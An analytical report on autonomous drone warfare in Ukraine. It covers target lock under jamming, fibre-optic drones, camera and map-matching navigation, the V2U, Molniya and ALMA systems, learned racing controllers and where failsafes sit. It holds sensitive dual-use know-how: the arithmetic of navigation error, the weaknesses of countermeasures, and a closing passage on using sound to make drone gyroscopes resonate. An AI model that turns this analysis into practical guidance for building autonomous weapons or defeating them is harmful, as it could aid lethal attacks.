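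Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) attributes the navigation to ArduPilot, an autopilot that it says kept drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal. It also cites reports that Ukraine trained software on old Russian aircraft in museums to find the bombers' weak spots. Janes found evidence of pre-programmed waypoints in a released image but thought that operators had probably taken manual control near the aircraft. This fits Maliuk's account, reported by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, that each pilot had a specific target aircraft and a model of the terrain to prepare with.

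The SBU did not say how many drones lost their signal, whether jamming was the cause, or how many of those drones hit anything. A parked bomber is also an unusually easy target for a drone following a stored route, because it doesn't move. The operation is good evidence that a drone can continue an attack after losing its link, but weak evidence about how well software can pursue a moving target.

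A Russian recording described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* is closer to a demonstration of target lock. It shows the intercepted video feed of a Ukrainian FPV drone that locks on to its target and continues after losing the pilot's signal. The recording runs past that point, so the drone was still transmitting video and had probably lost only the command link. This single recording shows that the method can work in combat, but not how often it does.

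### Hornets, Gerans and other systems in 2026

By August 2026, soldiers were describing target lock as a common tool. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider that operators often lose the signal just before impact. He called target lock very useful, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency that relayed the interview.

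One of his examples was the Hornet, a mid-range attack drone that communicates with its operator through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Even without jamming, steep dives and sharp turns can point its antenna away from the satellites and break the connection, and target lock lets the drone continue its attack in those cases too.

Euromaidan Press (2026) describes a larger role for the Hornet's software. In its June account, the drone finds targets and the operator only approves them, which makes the drone "very hard to jam". The operator still needs a working link to approve a target. If the link fails first, jamming prevents the strike because a rule requires human approval, much as jamming lands a consumer drone because of a failsafe setting. Jamming could no longer stop the drone at this stage if the user dropped that rule, though the user might lose its protection against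 mistakes.

TFL-1, a module made by The Fourth Law, works with several types of drone and lets the attack continue if the link fails after the pilot has chosen a target. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says the operator of the LITAVR drone controls only its speed during the final approach. These descriptions come from a manufacturer and a government at war, and neither includes test results.

Russia uses the same method. According to The Kyiv Independent's reporting from October to December 2026, some Gerans have cameras that can guide them to a target after a pilot selects it, even if jamming then cuts the radio link. The newspaper also reports that Russia can already launch hundreds of such drones in a night. These Gerans need the link until a pilot selects the target, so jamming it before then can still be effective.

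Some drones that reached Kyiv under jamming appear not to have used target lock. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov on the attack of 2 December 2026, which killed at least nine people. He said that one system of jammers now protected the capital against satellite-guided Shaheds and another against radio-controlled ones, so the remaining drones struck practically "at random". Target lock is meant to hit a chosen object, so random strikes suggest these drones were flying on inertial guidance towards a general area.

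Few people in the industry describe these drones as fully autonomous. Zhluktenko said that every system on the battlefield, including those that follow a route by comparing camera images with stored maps, still relied heavily on a person. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) expects operators to remain necessary for years because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may develop an error along the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

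### How much jamming still achieves

Some analysts and soldiers hold that jamming still defeats most drones because most need a pilot. Others think cheap target lock is making jamming obsolete. Little data is available to settle the disagreement, especially on the share of drones lost to jamming and the share fitted with target lock.

Estimates of losses are old and imprecise. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) repeat an estimate that about 10,000 drones are lost each month, mostly to jamming and spoofing. But Ukraine alone built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, or about 160,000 a month, so 10,000 would be about 6% of that output. The official whom Reuters interviewed in July 2024 called jamming the main reason for low hit rates, which suggests that a far larger share is lost. The estimate probably describes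 an earlier stage of the war, when both sides flew far fewer drones.

CSIS reports that in 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance for target lock, about 0.5% of that year's production. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance, but notes that Ukraine had published no purchasing goal.

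The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By November, Reuters was reporting dozens of Ukrainian systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones. In August 2026, Zhluktenko referred to "many" drones but gave no percentage.

The evidence that jamming works therefore comes mainly from what soldiers do and report. Hunder reports that Mex and other pilots worked in interference so dense that many drones on both sides fell before reaching their targets. Russia has also found ways to disrupt Starlink. In July 2026, Hunder reported that a system called Volna Kupol Garant can destabilise the connection over about 20 square kilometres and that Ukraine had detected about ten of these systems. Most Ukrainian strike drones use Starlink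 for guidance, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine’s drones* (2026).

If the affected area is a circle, its radius is about 2.5 kilometres. CSIS says a drone can usually lock on from 1 to 2 kilometres away, so a jammer of this kind next to the target could break the link before the pilot marks anything. Ukrainian crews considered the threat serious enough to hunt the jammers, and one regiment helped to strike two of them. Such a powerful transmitter is easy to locate, a drawback that a small jammer on a vehicle largely avoids.

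The case against jamming is strongest for those small jammers, because they work only near the target and target lock takes over before the drone gets there. The Fourth Law says its module costs $50 to $100, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. If these claims are even roughly right, an attacker can make a short-range jammer nearly useless for much less than the cost of a few extra drones.

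Both sides can be right about different parts of the war. Suppose ordinary drones hit 15% of the time and drones with target lock 75%, the midpoints of CSIS's ranges. If one drone in six has target lock, those drones produce half of all hits, while three-quarters of the drones launched still fail. Jamming and other defences would therefore look more effective to a soldier counting wrecked drones than to one counting damaged vehicles. If only 0.5% of drones had target lock, as in 2024, they would produce about 2.5% of hits.

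Jamming still reduces the number of drones that arrive, although this helps the defender little if the attacker can afford to lose them. It also forces pilots to mark their targets early, from further away and with a poorer picture. But it no longer reliably protects a vehicle against a drone that has already locked on.

### A cable instead of a radio

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming without autonomy. It unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. There is no radio link to jam, so the pilot can steer until impact.

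Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth. The share may be different in Ukraine's other forces. Even so, the figure weakens the argument that most drones need a pilot and jamming therefore works against most of them, because even a drone that depends completely on its pilot can be immune to jamming.

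The use of cable-guided drones suggests that jamming had been effective against radio-controlled ones. A cable limits a drone's range and can snag or break, so units would have little reason to use one if their radio links worked.

### When the pilot can no longer call off the strike

Jamming a drone before it locks onto its target usually makes the strike fail, because the pilot can no longer aim. After the lock, the drone can aim without the pilot, and jamming mainly removes the pilot's ability to stop it.

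In the earlier example, a drone locks on at 1 kilometre and meets jamming at 300 metres. The pilot has 28 seconds to reconsider, then no order can get through for the last 12. In those 12 seconds, a person walking at normal speed could cover about 17 metres and come within range of the explosion. The pilot might also realise that the vehicle is an ambulance or belongs to friendly forces. ZIR's maker says its system can operate autonomously for up to 3 kilometres, which at the same speed would extend the period without control to two minutes.

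The pilot may watch the strike on video without being able to stop it, because a jammer beside the target can block the command to turn away while the video still gets through.

Ukraine requires a human to make every strike decision, according to Hunder. Target lock satisfies that rule when the pilot marks the target, but jamming can then prevent the pilot from reversing the decision while the drone is still in the air. Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses two kinds of human control. In one, a person takes part in the critical decision. In the other, the system carries out certain stages by itself while an operator watches and can intervene. The second kind requires a link throughout, so a jammer can leave the drone operating unsupervised without affecting its software. Losing contact in this way matters for the attacker's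 legal duties as well as for safety.

Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones. A unit that switches on a jammer to protect itself could block another unit's order to call off a strike.

Clayton Swope, a security analyst at CSIS, accepts this loss of control as necessary to win. In *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines* (December 2024), he argued that armies can never be sure of a link and therefore need weapons that choose targets without one. He acknowledged that these weapons would make mistakes, as people do. He also expected countries with such weapons to jam more of the radio spectrum, because they would need less of it themselves. If so, orders to abort will become less reliable as more weapons become able to continue without a link.

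The Latvian company Origin Robotics makes an interceptor drone called Blaze that tracks its target with onboard software after a person approves the attack. According to UNIAN, Blaze is designed to destroy itself if its link breaks, rather than finish the strike.

| Drone | When jamming blocks its radio link | Can the pilot still call off the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone without target lock | Falls or flies on without aiming | No, but it will probably miss |
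| FPV drone on cruise control, before a lock | Holds its height, speed and direction | Only if the link returns |
| FPV drone after target lock | Continues to the target | No |
| Fibre-optic FPV drone | Is unaffected, because its commands travel by cable | Yes, while the cable is intact |
| Blaze interceptor | Destroys itself | The lost link ends the attack |

Blaze's design lets an enemy destroy the drone by jamming it. This may be acceptable for an interceptor flying over its owner's territory, where a stray warhead could land on the people it is defending. An FPV drone with the same design would destroy itself on almost every mission against a jammed position, so its owner has a strong reason to let it continue the strike after losing the pilot's signal.

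## Drones that navigate by camera and need no radio signal

With target lock, a pilot must still fly the drone to within a kilometre or two of its target. To do without radio for the whole flight, the drone must also find its own way there. It can navigate by camera because the ground looks different from place to place and radio jamming doesn't affect light.

Engineers use three methods for navigating by camera, often together. Optical flow, which many consumer drones use to hover, gives the drone's speed over the ground. Visual odometry adds up the drone's movement between frames to trace its path. Map matching finds where the drone is by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the terrain, while the other two methods only show how far it has moved from a known start.

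### Measuring how the ground moves

When a drone flies at speed v and height h with its camera pointing straight down, a point on the ground crosses the image at fv/h pixels per second, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a height of 100 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, the point moves across the image at 100 pixels per second. The software calculates the drone's speed by multiplying the measured pixels per second by h/f.

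Any error in the height therefore causes an equal percentage error in the speed. A barometer gives the height above the take-off point, not above the ground below. If the drone crosses a rise 20 metres high while its barometer reads 100 metres, the real height is 80 metres and the software overestimates the speed by 25%. A laser rangefinder pointing down avoids this error.

Tilting the drone also moves the image. If the drone in this example tilts at one degree per second, the ground shifts by about 9 pixels per second, which looks the same as flying at 1.7 metres per second. The software calculates this shift from the gyroscope readings and subtracts it.

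### Adding up motion between frames

Visual odometry software picks out distinctive points, such as the corners of roofs, and finds them again in the next frame. It calculates the change in the camera's position and angle that best explains how the points shifted in the image, and adds that change to the path so far. With a single camera, the software cannot determine distances from the images alone, because a model village seen from 10 metres can look the same as a real one seen from a kilometre. It needs a height reading or accelerometer data to set the scale.

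Errors also add up with distance. After 20 kilometres, a 1% error in scale makes the position wrong by 200 metres, and a one-degree error in heading puts the drone about 350 metres to one side. Random errors matter less because they partly cancel. An independent random error of one metre in every 100 metres typically adds up to only about 14 metres over the same distance.

Odometry's error grows mainly with distance, whereas inertial drift grows with time, even when the drone hovers. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 400 seconds. In that time, an uncorrected gyroscope with the 10-degree-an-hour bias from the earlier example would put the estimated position off by about 5 kilometres.

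### Matching the view to a stored map

For map matching, the owner loads aerial or satellite images with known coordinates before the flight. The software uses the drone's heading and height to rotate and scale the camera's view so that it matches the stored images. It then compares the view with the map at many positions and scores how well the light and dark areas line up at each one. The best-scoring position becomes the new estimate of the drone's location.

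In *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group, traces camera navigation to the American Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1980s. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile also navigates this way, using a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms and has a processor running at roughly 25 MHz. According to Molfar, a computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job, and Russia uses a module of this kind, called Susanin, in the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and a cheap attack drone called the Molniya.

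The maps also fit easily in a small drone's memory. A strip 60 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide, stored in black and white at half a metre per pixel, takes up about 480 megabytes before compression.

From a height of 500 metres, a one-degree error in the camera's angle shifts a map match by about 9 metres, and the map's coordinates may be slightly wrong. But these errors don't grow with the distance flown, so each good match removes the drift that has built up since the last one. The table assumes a 1% error in distance, a one-degree error in heading and map matches accurate to 10 metres.

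| Distance flown | Error along the route, odometry only | Error to the side, odometry only | Largest total error with a match every 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 20 m | 35 m | About 50 m |
| 20 km | 200 m | 350 m | About 50 m |
| 60 km | 600 m | 1,050 m | About 50 m |

A wrong match can be worse than none. If two villages look alike, the software may place the drone over the wrong one and steer from there. Odometry reduces this risk by limiting the search to the area around the drone's estimated position. After 2 kilometres without a match, that area extends some tens of metres from the estimate. After 20 kilometres, it extends ten times as far and covers a hundred times the area, so far more places might match by accident.

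Some drones compare the camera's view with a map only near the end of the flight. Iryna Terekh of Fire Point told UNN that her company uses this comparison to make the final correction before the target. This suits a drone that has flown most of the way on inertial navigation, because one good match near the end can remove the drift from the whole flight.

### Why a jammer has nothing to act on

A drone that navigates only by camera has no radio receiver to jam, and its map is already in memory. More jamming power makes no difference unless the signal is strong enough to disrupt the electronics directly, as a high-power microwave weapon does.

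A drone that navigates by camera is immune to radio interference only if its software uses no radio input. Many drones carry a satellite receiver as well as a camera, and their software may rely on satellite navigation whenever it seems to be working. Jamming would make such a drone switch to its camera, but spoofing could mislead it until it compared its camera images with a map and detected the error.

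A drone that transmits nothing also escapes sensors that listen for radio signals, though radar, microphones and people can still detect it.

### The V2U

The V2U is a small fixed-wing Russian attack drone. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) summarises details of captured examples that Ukraine's military intelligence agency published in June 2025. The agency said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a computer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin module. It had found only one GPS module, and took this as a likely sign that Russia was giving up satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. It assumed the drone compared its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain.

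The single GPS module is weak evidence, because one is enough to navigate by satellite. The captured drones also had a modem with a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card, and a pilot could fly them through it. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes this modem as the main emphasis of the design, with computer vision "presumably" assisting. The V2U of June 2025 could receive both satellite and mobile signals, and a defender could have jammed either.

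Later wrecks support the claim of autonomy much better. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication. A single missing modem could have burned or broken off, but the lack of modems across a whole later batch suggests that the makers removed them. However, CSIS does not give the number of wrecks.

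How the later V2U navigates is less clear. CSIS reports a laser altimeter and terrain-based flight profiles, which let the drone fly low without GPS. The altimeter could supply the height that optical flow needs, but the drone could also use it only to stay clear of the ground. CSIS does not report that the GPS module was removed along with the modem, and it gives no figure for how far the drone strays from its route.

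CSIS also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones chose their targets as a group. But V2Us still had modems at the time, so a person could have seen the vehicles on video and ordered the change. Investigators would need the drones' logs or a record of their mobile traffic to determine whether a person or the drones made the decision.

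The drones may coordinate by using their cameras to recognise the distinctive markings on each other's wings, but CSIS calls this an inference that nobody can confirm with certainty. If it is right, jamming could not break up the formation, although darkness or fog might.

Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who has reported most often on the V2U, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was flying 30 to 50 sorties a day with it in three areas of the front, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. That would be roughly 900 to 1,500 a month, more than a handful of prototypes. But the drone still had a modem then, so the estimate doesn't show how many flights had no pilot.

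### The Molniya without a control antenna

The Molniya is simpler and much cheaper. Russian volunteers first built it in garages from foam and plywood, and CSIS puts its initial cost at about $300. All mass-produced versions have a basic form of target lock, but a pilot normally flies the drone by radio and marks the target.

On 1 July 2026 Beskrestnov, then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, wrote on Telegram that a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had attacked a Ukrainian facility. As UNIAN quotes the post, he had previously seen this setup only on the V2U, which he believed Russia was using to train a neural network. He called this a bad sign and said that navigation, target search and attack "will be" fully autonomous.

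Two days later he published a photograph and said that Russia was using the autonomous version on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to 24 Kanal's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026). He warned that drone detectors no longer gave protection, but the report gives no number of attacks. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that he also said both sides were in the early stages of combat testing systems that select targets by themselves. The claims of mass use and early testing could both be true if many of the drones fly to a place chosen in advance and only a few choose their own targets.

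Some later coverage went further than the post of 1 July. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* states as fact that the drone follows programmed waypoints, finds and attacks a target by itself, and emits no radio signals. Only a radio recording made during the flight, not an examination of the wreck, could confirm the last claim.

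A missing antenna could also have other explanations. The antenna may have broken off on impact, or the makers may have hidden it inside the fuselage, since radio waves pass through foam and plywood. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable needs no control antenna either, though it would normally leave a spool and some cable behind. Beskrestnov specialises in military radio and would probably have checked for all of these, so his report deserves more weight than a passer-by's photograph. But it describes only one drone, and he belongs to one side's defence establishment.

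Even if the drone had no radio, it could have flown most of the way on a compass and inertial sensors and used the camera only to find a target. Molfar's report that some Molniyas carry the Susanin module makes camera navigation plausible, but doesn't show that this drone had it.

The Molniya's computer could help show what the drone was able to do. Molfar says that a small, cheap computer can match maps and steer towards an object the pilot has chosen, but that detecting and classifying targets takes a more powerful one, such as a Jetson Orin. Published accounts disagree on which kind the Molniya carried. Mediafax identifies a board called the FlyCore FC-202, while TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* suggests the Nvidia computer. Files recovered from the computer would be better evidence than either name. Stored terrain images would point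 to map matching, and a flight log could show when the drone chose its target.

Other Molniyas still rely on radio. UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* describes a larger model that sends data over a digital link. It also reports that in November 2026 a Ukrainian unit destroyed a building from which Russian crews were directing Molniya strikes. A defender who stopped jamming because of the July report would be more exposed to drones that still need their pilots.

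### The ALMA trial in Sweden

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target is a demonstration by ALMA, a project to build a cheap loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then attacks). The Swedish arms maker BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone, and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the image-recognition software. They tested the drone in Sweden in January 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дроны НАТО обойдут РЭБ* (2026).

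Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano to independently pick* describes a mission that a person started by pressing a button. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, worked out the positions of possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

People had chosen the drone's parameters, including the type of vehicle to attack, and had set in advance the priorities it used to rank targets. The drone also relied on a map drawn by a person, as Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The software decided which object in view best fitted those instructions.

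The demonstration is good evidence that recognition and ranking can run on board, but weaker evidence that the drone could complete its mission under jamming. A pilot stood by to take over if something went wrong, so the drone probably had a working radio link throughout the flight. Tom's Hardware reports that the mission did not need communication, but doesn't explain how the drone knew its own position. If it used satellite navigation to locate the targets, jamming those signals could have disrupted the mission.

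The short flight was also an easy test of navigation. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover at most 6.4 kilometres in 320 seconds. Scaleout gave that speed for another demonstration that winter. Over that distance, odometry with a 1% error would be off by only 64 metres.

In a later test, Scaleout cut the connection to a computer in an Uppsala laboratory, and the computer kept analysing images at full speed. This confirms that the recognition software does not need a connection, but the computer was on the ground, so the test did not cover navigation in flight.

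| Drone | What people observed | Who reports it | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U, mid-2025 | A powerful computer, one GPS module and a mobile modem | Ukrainian military intelligence | That it matched its camera's view to stored photographs |
| V2U, late 2025 | Wrecks without a modem | CSIS | How it navigated, and whether the drones coordinated by sight |
| Molniya, July 2026 | A wreck with a camera and computer but no control antenna | Beskrestnov | That it had no radio at all, and that it chose its own target |
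| ALMA, January 2026 | The drone picked a vehicle and struck it | Scaleout, through press reports | That it would have succeeded under jamming |

### What gets in a camera's way

Camera navigation fails when something hides the ground or changes how it looks. The effect depends heavily on where this happens and how long it lasts.

Smoke along the route does very little to stop a drone that navigates by camera. At 20 metres per second, the drone crosses a smoke screen 500 metres wide in 25 seconds. It can navigate by its inertial sensors during that time, and an accelerometer bias of 0.001 g adds only about 3 metres of error. Smoke around the target helps a defender more because it hides the target when the drone has to aim. A moving vehicle may then escape, but a drone that holds its course may still hit a parked one. Thermal cameras can see through some kinds of smoke.

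Cloud can hide the ground for the whole flight. Above an unbroken layer, a drone's downward-facing camera records only the cloud tops, which move with the wind. If the software treated them as the ground, its position estimate would be off by 4 kilometres after 400 seconds in a wind of 10 metres per second. Open water causes a similar problem, because waves move and one patch looks much like another.

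The drone can fly under the cloud instead, but then its camera covers less ground. A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 580 metres wide from a height of 500 metres. From 50 metres the strip is only 58 metres wide and may contain nothing but a field.

In darkness, a camera needs longer exposures, which blur the picture. In the earlier example, where the ground moves at 100 pixels per second, a one-millisecond exposure blurs the image by 0.1 pixels, while a 100-millisecond exposure blurs it by 10 pixels, enough to wipe out many of the details that odometry follows. A thermal camera works at night but makes map matching harder, since a warm road may look bright in a thermal image but dark in a daytime photograph.

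The map can also be out of date. Snow covers fields and paths, farmers harvest crops, and shelling destroys the buildings that served as landmarks. Shadows change too, and a building 10 metres high casts one about 17 metres long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon but only 6 metres long at 60 degrees. Map matching can still work after some of these changes if enough of the scene stays the same, but scenes change fastest at a front line.

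Scaleout tested its recognition software in snow at −18 °C. Tom's Hardware reports that the software processed 30 frames a second with a delay of about 30 milliseconds, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 60 centimetres. This shows that the hardware works in the cold and the software can run fast enough to steer by. The test didn't measure how well a drone could match snowy ground to a map made in summer, and the account includes no trial at night or in fog or smoke.

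Decoys work against target recognition rather than navigation. CSIS says the V2U's software recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion, without understanding what they are, so a convincing dummy vehicle might attract it. Patterns designed to fool a neural network might also mislead it. A dummy can also mislead a drone about distance. Scaleout's software can estimate distance from the size of a known object in the image, and a half-size model 100 metres away looks as large as the real vehicle at 200 metres.

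Defeating a drone's map matching takes far more work than building a decoy. The matching depends on the whole scene, so a defender would have to change the appearance of roads, buildings and fields over a wide area. A decoy does not stop the drone either, and the warhead still explodes, but in a place the defender prefers.

A bright light shone into the lens can overload the camera's sensor and hide part or all of the picture. The light needs a direct path to the lens and has to stay on it while the drone moves. A defender at the target is well placed to do this, because a drone with a forward camera flies almost straight towards the light. Someone off to the side of the route has little chance against a camera that points at the ground. The glare may blind the pilots of other aircraft, which limits the use of such lights near airports.

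None of these obstacles is certain to stop a drone, because one that can't navigate by camera continues on its other sensors or carries out a preprogrammed response.

Molfar argues that large numbers of drones make up for mistakes, so even software with a 25% error rate would be good enough. This is true when the failures are independent, because three-quarters of the drones still succeed. But thick cloud or a moonless night can blind every drone in an attack at once, although the attacker can usually wait for better conditions.

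## Neural networks that fly the aircraft, and attacks on their sensors

The camera-guided drones in Ukraine use neural networks mainly to recognise objects, and conventional software then works out how to steer. Other drones have a learned controller, a neural network that does part or all of the flying. Racing drones are the best-documented examples because universities build them, publish the designs and race them against people.

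### What goes into Swift's network and what comes out

Swift is an 870-gram racing quadcopter from the University of Zurich and Intel Labs. Its software has two parts, perception and control (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*).

The drone first estimates its position by combining visual odometry with inertial sensor data. At racing speed the images blur and the estimate drifts. To correct the drift, a neural network detects the corners of the gates, the square frames that mark the course. The software then calculates the drone's position from those corners and a map of the gates.

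The control network never receives an image. It receives 31 numbers from the perception software and produces four.

| Input or output | Count |
|---|---|
| Input: the drone's position | 3 |
| Input: its velocity | 3 |
| Input: its orientation, as a rotation matrix | 9 |
| Input: the four corners of the next gate, relative to the drone | 12 |
| Input: the network's previous command | 4 |
| Output: total thrust | 1 |
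| Output: rate of rotation about each axis | 3 |

The network is small, with two layers of 128 artificial neurons, or about 21,000 adjustable numbers. The onboard computer runs it in 8 milliseconds.

The four outputs go to a separate flight controller running Betaflight, open-source software for piloted racing drones. Betaflight compares the requested rotation rates with the gyroscope's readings and sets each motor's speed. Human racers send the same four quantities with their sticks, so Swift's network replaces the pilot and leaves Betaflight's conventional balance loop in place.

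### Training in simulation

The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. A simulator flew 100 virtual drones in parallel. At each step, the reward was

reward = progress + view + smoothness − crash

The progress term is proportional to how much closer the drone has come to the centre of the next gate since the last step. The view term rewards keeping that gate in front of the camera, and the smoothness term discourages abrupt commands. Hitting a gate or the ground subtracts 5 points and ends the attempt. Training took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on an ordinary workstation.

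A network trained this way can fail on a real drone because real air and sensors differ from simulated ones. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recorded about 50 seconds of real flight while cameras around the room measured the drone's true position. They added the errors they found to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million steps. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, three rival methods that lacked this data could not complete a lap.

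No part of the reward concerns stopping, hovering or landing. None of the 31 inputs carries an order to stop, so the network cannot respond to one. It calculates a thrust and a rotation from whatever numbers it receives, for as long as the computer runs it.

### From Zurich to Abu Dhabi

Swift raced three champions over three laps of a 75-metre course, after each champion had practised there for a week. It won 15 of 25 races, beating Alex Vanover 5 times out of 9, Thomas Bitmatta 4 out of 7 and Marvin Schaepper 6 out of 9. It also set the fastest time by half a second. Eight of its ten defeats followed a collision with a gate or the other drone, and in the other two it was slower.

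An earlier Zurich drone beat the same three pilots in time trials in June 2022. According to *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), its learned controller received near-perfect position data from a motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with cameras around the arena. Data measured outside a drone normally reaches it by radio, so a jammer could probably have cut the controller off from its position data. Swift uses the same kind of network but measures its position on board during a race, so it doesn't have this weakness.

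The Zurich races took place on a track the researchers knew well, but in April 2025 independent organisers in Abu Dhabi supplied the drones, built the course and banned any outside positioning system. A team from Delft University of Technology won the main time trial and then the knockout tournament against human pilots. The field included 13 other autonomous drones and three racing champions, according to the European Space Agency, whose researchers originally developed the type of control network the team used.

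*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, which weighed 966 grams, reached 28 metres per second and carried only one camera and inertial sensors. Its best official time in the knockout rounds, 16.59 seconds for two laps, was about 2.5 seconds faster than any other competitor's. However, the results list no finishing time for its three human opponents or for either finalist in the last race. The tournament is therefore better evidence of the drone's speed than of its reliability.

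The Delft team trained several networks, and the faster ones were less dependable. The safest completed 88% of its 43 flights, while the one that won the time trial completed five of seven (71%).

Their control network has three layers of 64 neurons and runs 500 times a second. Unlike Swift's, it sends commands straight to the motors, so it replaces the balance loop as well as the pilot. The team varied most properties of the simulated aircraft during training, such as drag and motor response, by up to 40 or 50% so that the network could cope with differences between drones.

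### What a jammer could still affect

Both drones do everything on board, from capturing images to driving the motors. The camera sends images by cable to a computer, which estimates the drone's position and passes it to the control network. The network's commands reach the motors by wire. Jamming would not stop any of these steps.

Jamming could keep a drone on the ground if its software waits for a radio order to start. An acoustic signal started Swift's races, although Kaufmann and colleagues do not explain how it reached the drone's computer. Once the drone is flying, jamming can only block orders to change or end the flight. In Abu Dhabi, jamming might also have spoiled the official times, which the organisers measured using radio signals from video transmitters, but the drones would have kept racing.

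Losing the stop order matters more on a fast drone, because there is less time to find another way to stop it. Even with a working link, a person's reaction time limits what the order can achieve. Kaufmann and colleagues put the average delay between seeing and acting at 220 milliseconds for expert pilots and 40 milliseconds for Swift. The Delft drone travels about 6 metres in 220 milliseconds at top speed.

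Interference from inside the aircraft brought the Delft drone down. Long camera cables bent during hard manoeuvres and touched other components, including a storage drive that gave off electrical noise. In ten recorded flights, this corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted. In the worst case it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next. Another flight ended in a crash when the camera failed completely.

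An ordinary jammer would not normally disturb a cable this way, although high-power microwave weapons can. The incident does show how one learned controller behaved after losing some of its information. The software kept estimating the drone's position from its inertial sensors, and the network kept flying the race using that estimate.

### Where the failsafe sits

A failsafe for such a drone is ordinary code outside the network. When it detects a lost link, an order to stop, or a similar condition, it replaces the network's commands with its own. Kaufmann and colleagues do not describe a failsafe for Swift, but Betaflight would be a natural place for one because it sits between the network and the motors. If the failsafe took over there, Betaflight could still balance the drone while it slowed and landed.

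On a piloted drone, the flight controller's failsafe counts the time since the last radio message from the pilot. On a drone like Swift, the same commands arrive by wire from an onboard computer, so the timer would run out if the computer crashed, but not if a jammer blocked every radio signal. To make the drone land when jammed, the designer has to add a separate check on a radio link that the drone doesn't otherwise need.

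Removing the conventional balance loop makes an orderly stop harder. Code on the Delft drone could still intercept the network's motor commands, but landing the drone would require another controller, such as a conventional one kept in reserve or a second network trained to land. A designer could also train the racing network to accept a stop order. Without any of these, the code could stop the drone only by cutting the motors.

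A fast drone keeps moving after its motors are cut. If Swift's motors stopped while it was flying 5 metres above the ground at 22 metres per second, its approximate top speed, it would fall for one second and travel 22 metres before hitting the ground. With its motors running, it could in principle stop from that speed in about 6 metres, ignoring the time it needs to tilt. The motors can produce 4.1 times the drone's weight in thrust, enough to hold its height and brake at almost four times the acceleration of gravity. Its controller would have to keep working for about half a second while it braked.

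If the designer leaves out the failsafe code, a drone whose stop order is blocked continues until its task ends, its battery runs down or it hits something. Bahnam and colleagues describe "fail-safe strategies", but these reject corrupted images and implausible gate positions so that the drone can keep racing. A consumer drone's failsafe usually ends the flight instead, so a buyer who read only that a learned controller had a failsafe could easily expect the wrong kind.

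### Sound that shakes a gyroscope

A drone that does not rely on radio signals still depends on its sensors, and an attacker can try to disturb those instead. The gyroscope is an obvious target because the drone needs it to stay level.

Small drones use gyroscopes on a chip. Inside, a tiny mass vibrates in one direction. When the chip rotates, the mass also moves sideways, and the electronics measure that movement to calculate how fast the drone is turning. A loud sound at the right pitch can make the mass resonate. The chip then registers rapid rotation even when the drone is still.

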